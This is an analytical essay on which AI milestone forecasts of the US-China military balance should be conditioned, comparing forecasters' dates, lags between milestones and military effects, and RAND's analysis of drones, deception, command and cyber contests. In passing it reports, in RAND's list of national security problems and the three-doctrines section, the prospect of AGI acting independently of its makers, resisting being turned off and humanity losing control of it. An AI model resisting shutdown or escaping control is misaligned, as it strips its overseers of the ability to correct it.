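# Which AI milestone should forecasts of the military balance be conditioned on?

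## What these forecasts predict and what they assume

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change which great powers can defeat or coerce which others, and researchers in universities, think tanks and AI organisations have begun to forecast when. They usually focus on the United States and China. They commonly pick an AI achievement, such as a system that can do most human intellectual work, estimate when it will arrive, and then reason about its military consequences. The achievement is called the forecast's conditioning milestone because the military part of the forecast applies only if the milestone has been reached.

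Forecasters pick very different milestones, partly because they come from different fields. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, which works only within a particular domain. AI researchers and company heads talk more about systems that match or exceed people at nearly everything. The word "shift" also refers to several events in this literature, some far more drastic than others.

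### The military balance

A military balance is a comparison of how the forces of one state or alliance would fare against those of another. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), Andrew Marshall, then an analyst at the American research institute RAND, gave the classic explanation of why this comparison is hard. He argued that a country's military power can be estimated only relative to another country's. He doubted that the common remark that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960 meant much, since other countries' forces had been growing too.

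Marshall thought that counting soldiers, divisions and bombers avoided the problem of estimating military power. Counts leave out geography, bases and supply, and can lead readers to assume that equal forces have equal power. In 1940, for example, Germany overran French and British forces that were about equal to its own in numbers and equipment. A serious estimate needs a description of each side's forces and a method for working out how a fight between them would go, given where it takes place, how it starts and what technology each side has. Marshall was not even sure that military power is transitive, since A might lose to C even if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C.

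An AI milestone is, at best, evidence of what one side may later add to its forces. A forecast that names only the milestone omits the other items on Marshall's list, which the forecaster still has to supply. AI also makes military strength harder to measure. Rival governments can count planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise measures of what an AI system can do, so Rendall and colleagues expect them to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance.

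The military balance is relative, so a milestone that both rivals reach in the same month may not change it, though it may if the new technology suits one side's geography or industry better. A forecaster therefore has to say which side reaches the milestone first and how long before its rival, an interval called the lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes the lead in its account of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The study divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. The lead is the length of the third phase.

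*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) contrasts two views of how large a lead in AI capability must be to give its owner dominance. Advocates of a race to AGI seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives its owner dominance over everyone below, including a rival at N − 1. Alternatively, there may be no such level, and dominance may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against a rival's level 15. If there is a threshold, a tiny lead is enough, and the shift in the military balance starts when the leader crosses it. If only the gap matters, no milestone can date the shift by itself, because a milestone's effect on the balance depends on how far behind the rival is.

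Leads also grow and shrink. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state that steals the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) may catch up at once, provided it has the skill to use them.

### Four events that go by the name of a shift

The mildest change these forecasts predict is that the ships, aircraft and units a state already has find targets sooner, hide better or coordinate faster. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND organise this subject around four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. A notice of their report, Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions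 in Future Warfare*, quotes their advice that the US military use AI for mass, deception, mission command (leaving decisions to subordinate commanders) and cyber resilience. Even real gains like these can leave the balance unchanged if the rival makes similar ones. The balance has shifted only when a different side would prevail in a serious conflict, or could coerce the other.

A larger claim is that one great power could gain superiority in conventional war, meaning it could beat the other's armed forces so long as nobody used nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a strong version of this, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. Their examples of weapons that might bring this about include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly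 destroys a country's critical infrastructure.

A forecast of conventional superiority does not imply any particular political result, because a state can win battles without getting what it wants from them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity.

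Military superiority is different from the ability to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon compares an intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size, strength and skill decide. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and America's vast superiority has given Washington no noticeable power to make it stop building weapons. AI that gave a state military superiority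 would therefore not necessarily let it coerce a nuclear-armed rival, at least while the rival keeps a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could still retaliate after an attack.

The most extreme event is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote it, requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the actor must be able to secure its preferred outcomes and sustain that position indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a near-equivalent, "strategic monopoly", in which one state upends the nuclear balance altogether and can decide its rivals' fate. This notion is also relative. A 2020 entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, notes that a technology good enough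 to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing these up. Someone who expects AI to improve targeting and someone who denies that AI will ever bring world domination can both be right. Fearon holds that AGI would have significant consequences for militaries but would not much increase a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed opponent.

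### How a conditional forecast works

A conditional forecast has the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An example is "if the new bridge opens, house prices across the river will rise within two years". This forecast can be sound even if the bridge never opens, but predicting when prices will rise also requires an estimate of when the bridge will open.

A complete forecast of the military balance has three parts: a date for the milestone, a predicted effect, and the lag between the milestone and the effect. The milestone date plus the lag gives the date of the effect. Some forecasts leave out one or more of these parts. CNAS, for instance, makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and considers what would follow, so it describes effects without dating them.

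There is a lag because a state must first turn an AI system into a weapon or a war plan. According to CNAS, a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

Suppose country A reaches a milestone eighteen months before country B, and each needs three years to turn it into working forces. A's military advantage then begins three years after A reaches the milestone and lasts eighteen months, until B's forces are ready. In this case, the lag between milestone and forces determines when the advantage begins, and A's lead determines how long it lasts. By the time the advantage begins, B has already had the milestone for eighteen months. If B's lag were eighteen months instead of three years, A would have no advantage, even though it reached the milestone first. A forecast therefore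 needs a milestone date and a lag for each country.

The forecast date of an AI milestone can depend on unstated assumptions. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, acknowledged in its mid-2026 update that it had not been clear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. The group now forecasts for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A military date calculated by adding a lag to one of these forecasts assumes the same pace, and actual development may be slower.

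Another such condition is that the AI stays under control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Proponents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and they assume that the actor can control the AI. Proponents of the "extinction doctrine" expect a similar pace of progress but think that humanity will lose control, in which case it hardly matters which state was ahead. The "replacement doctrine" covers a broad family of views on which AI takes over much human work but doesn't produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. On these views, none of the proposed milestones leads to a decisive strategic advantage, though some might still lead to the milder kinds of shift.

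### The candidate milestones

| Milestone | What has happened when it arrives |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. |
| Automated AI research | AI systems do all or most of the work of AI research and development. |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
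| Automated production | AI and robots run the mines, factories and power plants that make chips, machines and weapons. |
| Autonomous cyber operations | AI breaks into computer networks and acts on them from start to finish without human direction. |
| Strategic planning | AI chooses aims, means and the sequence of action against an opponent who adapts. |

Think tanks and security scholars usually choose AGI as the milestone, but some define it more strictly than others. CNAS defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues require AI to equal the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require it to equal them in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, each contributor could choose a definition. Fearon's covers everything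 from present-day language models to superintelligence because, he explains, people have based claims of a military revolution on each of them.

Forecasters who model AI progress itself tend to start with automation inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project estimates when the automated coder will arrive and then how long the later milestones will take. In the group's plots of its forecasts, "AGI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a far higher bar than the one at CNAS. Automated AI research is also central to the dominance doctrine. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who hold this doctrine expect automated research to make a small lead insurmountable.

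Strategists who expect the sole owner of superintelligence to dominate, including Hendrycks and colleagues, use superintelligence as their milestone. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". An official American document may therefore now use the word for any AI, but forecasters of the military balance mean the much stronger system in the table. Automated production matters most to those who think industrial output decides wars, and Amadori and colleagues list it among the capabilities that the dominance camp expects from advanced AI.

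People who start from the study of war tend to focus on the narrower abilities. One of the four competitions in the RAND report by Heitzenrater and colleagues is between cyber offence and cyber defence. Weisiger uses the term AGI, but part of what he examines is closer to strategic planning, namely how much a state would gain from a machine that makes better decisions than human commanders. Cyber skill and planning skill come in degrees, so anyone who conditions a forecast on them must also specify how skilled the AI has to be and against which opponent.

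These milestones need not arrive together or in a fixed order, so a forecaster who watches for only one may miss another. A milestone that arrives long before any military effect, or only after it, is of little use for dating that effect, however impressive the engineering. Which milestone would best help a forecaster predict when the balance between great powers will shift?

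## How the choice of milestone moves the military date

The choice of milestone can move the military date by years, and in one well-known case by decades, because forecasters expect the milestones at different times. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers about two milestones. "Human-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" meant that machines could do so for every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for the tasks and 2116 for the occupations, so a forecast that placed a military shift three years after the milestone would date it to 2050 or 2119. An occupation consists of tasks, so a 69-year gap makes little sense as a belief about technology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that answers also changed a lot depending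 on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

Forecasters in 2026 put the milestones much sooner and much closer together, though still years apart.

### Dates from AI forecasters

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a sequence of milestones that begins with the automated coder. The next is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the expert-level system that the group also calls AGI, and the last is superintelligence.

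The group moved its dates earlier several times in 2026. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo thought the automated coder was 50% likely to arrive by late 2029, which was his median date. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was early 2032. In the spring, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than the pair expected. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

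In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's post quoted Kokotajlo's new dates as October 2027 for the automated coder, by the method he weighted most heavily, November 2028 for TED-AI and December 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. One reader asked why the AI researcher should come after TED-AI, which already matches top experts at nearly everything. That question is a good reason not to read anything into differences of a month or two. Brendan Halstead's first forecast was more cautious. His model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he cut these to 60% and 80% because he felt they were too confident.

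By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of their group's forecasters thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters were reacting to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given the milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029. Any military date calculated from his August forecast therefore moved about a year closer in three months, without any news about armed forces.

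These dates also depend on how the forecasters model progress. Early in the year, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures Project's model for relying so heavily on one trend, the length of the tasks AI can complete. Changing a single parameter, which sets whether that trend speeds up, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness and in August added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all of them and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

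### Dates from national security practitioners

People who work on national security give later dates. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

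The questionnaire asked about "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems, which significantly surpass humans in all domains. Respondents gave an early date, a best guess and a late date for each. The median best guess was 2032 for AGI-like systems, and 80% of respondents expected them by 2035. The median for the transition to ASI-like systems was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen.

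The survey team also reports a median gap of five years between the two milestones, even though 2032 and 2038 are six years apart. Both figures can be right. To get the gap, one subtracts each respondent's first date from the second and takes the middle result, which need not equal the difference between the two middle dates. Suppose there were only three respondents:

| Respondent (invented) | AGI-like | ASI-like | Gap |
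|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
| B | 2032 | 2037 | 5 years |
| C | 2036 | 2040 | 4 years |

The median dates here are 2032 and 2038, which are six years apart, but the median gap is five years. Counting people who answered "never" as later than every year will also give a later median than leaving them out.

This was a convenience sample, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that it probably contains too many people who already consider AI important. All respondents were based in the United States. Seventeen gave early, middle and late dates that were out of order, so the team kept only their best guesses. The answers predate the autumn's evidence of faster progress, and several respondents said their forecasts had moved earlier in recent months.

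The team writes that its dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Model and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the milestones differ. A weakly general system is a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains, so similar dates for the two would suggest disagreement. TED-AI is if anything a higher bar than the survey's AGI-like systems, yet Kokotajlo's August median for it was more than three years earlier than the respondents' 2032.

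### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that precise definitions matter more as a milestone gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her example is her own definition of fully automated AI research, under which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She concedes that the 25% was arbitrary.

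She proposes three thresholds instead. Each depends on what would happen to a sector of the economy if its human workers disappeared. In every major sector so far, output would stop. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farming vastly more productive, but without people they would sit idle. A sector reaches "adequacy" when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing all the humans, even if humans are still better at many important subtasks. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

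Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, making six milestones. Production includes chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them and power plants. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked to learn that it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. Production comes later, since AI would have to learn to run mines and factories, and someone would have to build enough robots. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports her medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Counted from early 2026, research adequacy is roughly two years away, research parity four and production parity more than six, yet any of the three could be described as "AI automates AI".

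Cotra's last milestone, production supremacy, is so demanding that it almost includes the military effect. She thinks it would imply supremacy in practically any contest with a measurable physical outcome, including blowing something up, and that by then every country would rely on an entirely automated military. A forecaster who conditions on it needs to add hardly any lag between the milestone and the military effect. Research adequacy, by contrast, could arrive without any new weapons. Greenblatt includes the military effect more directly, because his definition of production parity also covers conflict. His median for it is late 2034, compared with early 2031 for research parity. Conditioning on a milestone like this makes it easy to forecast when the military effect will follow but hard to forecast the milestone itself, because its date already depends on how quickly armies can use AI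 and robots.

People can disagree about whether a loosely defined milestone has already been met. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026, Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, basically met this definition. She disagreed. If Ball was right, a forecaster who assumes a three-year lag between AGI and the military shift should expect the shift around the end of 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander uses a more concrete definition, AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his median date for it is 2034.

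The table sets these dates side by side, with the assumptions that are easiest to overlook.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Median | Assumption or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland, spring 2026 (*Q1 2026 timelines update*) | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | The group had not settled whether to allow for government slowdowns |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, August 2026 (AI Futures Project) | About October 2027 | AI develops as fast as is technically feasible |
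| Superhuman AI researcher | All the group's forecasters, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo, August 2026 (AI Futures Project) | November 2028 | AI develops as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI research parity | Cotra and Greenblatt (Greenblatt) | Early 2030 and early 2031 | Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation but mostly not for aggressive slowdowns |
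| 99% automation of AI research and development | METR | About 2032 | The model treats coding skill and research judgement as one ability |
| AGI-like systems | IST respondents (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 2032 | American practitioners only, surveyed before the autumn |
| AI production parity | Cotra (Greenblatt) | Mid-2032 | Requires robots and a supply chain as well as clever software |
| AI production parity, including conflict | Greenblatt | Late 2034 | The definition already contains military ability |
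| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | 2034 | 25% chance by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| ASI-like systems | IST respondents (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 2038 | Twenty respondents said never |

### From a milestone date to a military date

Three analysts could agree that the military balance will shift three years after the right milestone arrives, and disagree only about which milestone that is. The first uses the automated coder, for which Kokotajlo's spring median is 2028. The second uses the IST survey's median for AGI-like systems, and the third uses its median for ASI-like systems.

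| Milestone | Date | Shift with a three-year lag | Lag needed for a shift in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2028 | 2031 | 7 years |
| AGI-like systems | 2032 | 2035 | 3 years |
| ASI-like systems | 2038 | 2041 | −3 years |

The three agree exactly on how fast armed forces can absorb new technology, but their military dates are ten years apart. An official who read only the conclusions would think that they had very different views of that speed.

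The last column assumes that all three analysts expect the shift in 2035 and works backwards to the lag each would need. The first would need seven years, the second three, and the third minus three, which means that the shift comes before superintelligence does. This is possible if some weaker AI causes the shift, but then superintelligence was the wrong milestone to wait for. Someone who accepts the survey's date and also believes that only superintelligence can upset the balance cannot expect a shift in 2035.

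Not all of the ten-year spread comes from the milestones, because the dates come from different people. Kokotajlo expected TED-AI by the end of 2028, so he would hardly put superintelligence in 2038. Others are talking about much earlier dates still: in November the defence press carried a report by Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. ("As soon as" describes an early possibility, though, and should not go into the same sum as a median.)

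A cleaner test changes only the milestone and keeps the forecaster the same. With a three-year lag, the IST respondents' two medians give military dates six years apart. Cotra's medians for research parity and production parity give early 2033 and mid-2035, about two and a half years apart. Greenblatt's give early 2034 and late 2037, nearly four years apart. In these examples, the choice of milestone alone moves the military date by about two and a half to six years. The choice of forecaster can move it as much. In the spring, Kokotajlo and Lifland were two years apart on the automated coder, even though they work together and used the same definition. Greenblatt's median for TED-AI was around 2034, nearly six years after Kokotajlo's August median.

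Adding a lag to a median also tends to give too early an answer. Greenblatt explains that each step towards a milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, so the median for all the steps together is later than the sum of their medians. He thinks the median time from research parity to TED-AI is about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035. Adding this to his early-2031 median for research parity would suggest TED-AI around the end of 2032, but his actual median is almost two years later. Part of the difference comes from the pre-2035 condition, since he expects faster progress if research parity comes early. The lag between a milestone and its military effect could also be very long, so 2031, 2035 and 2041 are probably all a little early, even for people who accept every input.

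### The shifts that a conditional forecast leaves out

The balance might also shift in futures where the milestone has not arrived, which a conditional forecast doesn't cover. To get the overall probability of a shift by some year *t*, a forecaster has to add the two cases together:

P(shift by *t*) = P(shift by *t* given milestone by *t*) × P(milestone by *t*) + P(shift by *t* given no milestone by *t*) × P(no milestone by *t*)

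As an example with invented numbers, suppose a demanding milestone such as superintelligence has a 35% chance of arriving by 2035. Suppose also that the chance of a military shift by 2035 is 80% if the milestone arrives by then and 20% if it doesn't. The probability of a shift with the milestone is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the probability of a shift without it is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, for a total of 0.41. A forecaster who counts only the first case will report 28% and leave out nearly a third of the total probability.

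Most writing on the subject is about what happens after the milestone, so it is easy to overlook futures without it. Those futures can be quite ordinary. One practitioner in the IST survey argued that AI can keep improving national security capabilities, however likely one thinks AGI or superintelligence is.

A less demanding milestone makes the omission smaller. Suppose the same forecaster switches to the automated coder and gives it a 90% chance of arriving by 2035. Her view of the military balance hasn't changed, so the total must still be 0.41. She could get that total by putting the chance of a shift at 45% with the automated coder and 5% without it (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41). Leaving out the case where the automated coder doesn't arrive would then lower the total by only 0.005. But she would also learn much less from the milestone's arrival, which would raise her probability only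 from 41% to 45%, whereas the arrival of superintelligence would have raised it to 80%. Two forecasters who publish "80% if superintelligence arrives" and "45% if coding is automated" may therefore hold the same opinion.

The formula must also include the lag between a milestone and its military effect. A milestone that arrives in 2034 and takes three years to affect the military balance adds nothing to the chance of a shift by 2035. In the IST survey, 63% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities, but suppose we treat them as probabilities and assume that AGI is certain to shift the balance exactly three years after it arrives. The chance of a shift by 2035, given AGI by 2035, is then 0.63 ÷ 0.80, or about 79%. The remaining 21% is the chance that AGI arrives too late to have its effect by 2035.

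Anyone who thinks that governments might slow AI down also has to lower the AI Futures Project's probabilities before putting them into the formula.

### When the choice matters little

The choice of milestone matters little if the milestones come in quick succession, as they do in *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes AI systems that come close to fully automating coding in early 2027 and then speed up AI research, with superintelligence following in about a year. A rapid build-up of robots and factories begins in 2028. Adding a three-year lag to each milestone would give a military date of about 2030 from the automated coder and about 2031 from superintelligence. That one-year difference is small compared with the uncertainty about any single milestone. Alexander's 25% and 75% dates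 for AGI, for example, are eighteen years apart.

Greenblatt thinks that the earlier the milestones arrive, the closer together they tend to be. If research parity came in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter wait for TED-AI than if it came later. The order of some milestones may also depend on the speed of progress. His medians for TED-AI and for production parity with conflict are similar, but he expects TED-AI to come first if progress is fast, and armies of capable robots to come first if it is slow, because a robot factory doesn't require AI that beats every human expert. The choice of milestone therefore matters most to people who expect slow progress.

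By this reasoning, the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 makes a quick succession of milestones more likely but not certain. In August the AI Futures Project lowered its estimated chance of a very fast sequence after changing its model to include the time developers need to train new systems before they benefit from better algorithms. Halstead also worried about bottlenecks that a tidy mathematical model would leave out, and in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and TED-AI.

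Even a one-year gap between milestones can matter when judging how far ahead one state is. Suppose that superintelligence follows the automated coder by a year and that one country leads its rival by eighteen months. For six months, the leader would have superintelligence while the rival still lacked an automated coder. Forecasters who used different milestones would give dates within a year of each other, but they could form very different impressions of the leader's advantage.

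## The case for conditioning on AGI

Most forecasters expect AGI after the automated coder and before superintelligence, so a military forecast conditioned on AGI usually gives a date between those conditioned on the other two. The argument for choosing AGI is that military power depends on many kinds of work. Armed forces need pilots and infantry, but also mechanics, intelligence analysts, engineers, instructors, purchasing officers and people who keep track of spare parts. If strength depends on all this work at once, the balance should move when AI can do most of it, and AI that excels at a single job should matter much less.

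Suppose an air force takes ten hours to find and strike a target. Analysts spend two hours on satellite images, and others spend eight hours confirming the target, choosing a weapon, getting approval and briefing crews. AI that analysed the images instantly would cut the total to eight hours, while AI that could do every step, but only twice as fast as people, would cut it to five.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written for OpenAI, makes a historical version of the argument. It says that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic change have often influenced the balance of power more than specific weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock made for commercial navigation, let ships work out their longitude precisely, and countries that had been safe from European navies soon became vulnerable to them. The electric telegraph let governments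 command distant forces in almost real time. The paper accepts that specialised AI is already changing warfare, but suggests that general models, which OpenAI sells, may change it most. This history supports looking beyond weapons, but it doesn't show that the cause has to be general ability, because a chronometer does only one thing.

The argument also depends on a broad definition of AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd of RAND consider AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly all economically and militarily significant domains. That definition is broad enough. A system could meet the looser CNAS standard of human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks" and still be unable to run a supply depot. The AI must also be able to act autonomously, because otherwise it could advise a headquarters but could not take over much of the work. The collection by Kreps and colleagues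 notes that most definitions of AGI include some degree of autonomy.

### RAND's five national security problems

Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of dangers in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to reply in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change the instruments of national power, and with them the global balance.
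3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might teach people without specialist training to make dangerous weapons, though knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might act independently of its makers and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability: the race for AGI might itself provoke a conflict, because governments will act on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

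Empowered nonexperts and uncontrolled AI could hurt any country, so they don't obviously favour one great power over another. Instability can begin years before anyone has AGI. The remaining two problems, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, bear most directly on which side would prevail, and a different milestone seems to suit each. A wonder weapon may need only one extraordinary ability. Mitre's opening example, a company that can produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand, is closer to the automated coder than to AGI.

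The case for conditioning on AGI is stronger when the forecast concerns a systemic shift. Mitre imagines the United States, its allies and its rivals all adopting AGI at scale. In this scenario, AGI changes the basic contests of war, such as the one between forces that hide and forces that search for them. Weapons and organisations that suited the old conditions lose value, and states that can adapt gain influence.

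This process doesn't require either country to have a lead in AI. Suppose one country relies on a few superb aircraft and its rival can make thousands of cheap ones. If AI makes having more aircraft more valuable, the rival gains even if both countries get the same AI on the same day. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that being able to adopt a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. On this view, the arrival of AGI marks the start of a shift in the military balance, and a forecaster has to look at the two armed forces to work out which side it favors.

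### Which contests need general ability

RAND's report by Burdette and colleagues examines four competitions in future warfare, including the one between quantity and quality. It bases its case for quantity on a model of attrition dating from the First World War. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND's researchers compare 300 autonomous jets with 950 cheaper drones, and the drones win even though each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone.

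The model, Lanchester's square law, assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. Each side therefore loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting and to how lethal each one is. If *J* jets and *D* drones are left, 9*J*² − *D*² stays constant throughout the battle. At the start it is 9 × 300² − 950², or −92,500. When the last jet falls, *D*² is therefore 92,500, so about 304 drones survive. A ninefold advantage in lethality is worth only a threefold advantage in numbers, because the model squares the numbers.

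The result is fragile, since the jets would beat 890 drones. But prices strengthen the case for quantity. RAND's researchers estimate that a state could buy 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie for the price of one crewed Chinese J-20. It would need only three per J-20 to overcome a ninefold advantage in lethality. The researchers think nine to one is about the largest such advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated rival. They take the figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that edge over the American P-51D Mustang.

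Narrow AI may be enough to shift the military balance. A cheap drone has to fly, recognise targets and coordinate with nearby drones, but it doesn't need other abilities expected of AGI, such as writing contracts or designing vaccines. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the journalist Shashank Joshi describes drones in Ukraine that already use image recognition to guide themselves to a target despite electronic jamming.

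Hiding military forces and finding the enemy's requires a mixture of abilities. Searching satellite images for tanks is a narrow task, but deception is a broader one. RAND's researchers imagine "fog of war machines" that would direct decoys, fake radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. To do this well, AI would have to understand what the enemy believes and how its own side's forces work.

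The RAND team expects hiders to do well even against very capable AI. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an "NP-hard" problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Approximations may work well enough in ordinary cases, but a good hider will try to create hard ones. An AI also can't analyse information it doesn't have, however capable it is.

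The contest between centralised and decentralised command most clearly calls for general ability, because commanders have to weigh intelligence, supplies, morale, law and politics together. The RAND team does not expect AGI to let a single headquarters direct everything, or to let every unit act alone, because headquarters and units at the front would still know different things. AI would make both more capable, but they would still need to divide decisions between them.

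The balance between cyber offence and defence depends mostly on skill with software, which is comparatively narrow. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system that the defender has to protect entirely. RAND's researchers think AI could help defenders most by writing code with fewer flaws, although the AI systems that guard a network would also give attackers something new to compromise.

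The contest that most needs general ability is one where RAND expects no dramatic change, while cheap drones and better software could make a large difference well before AGI. Both points weaken the case for conditioning on AGI, but its supporters can reply that a state has to do reasonably well in all four contests, since a huge drone fleet is little use if the enemy can find its bases or disable its software. Redesigning an entire military around AI also takes many kinds of skilled work, though officers and politicians would still have to accept the new design. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't assimilate AI to someone facing a feast with a jaw wired shut.

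### How AGI could turn into power

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS proposes five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects.

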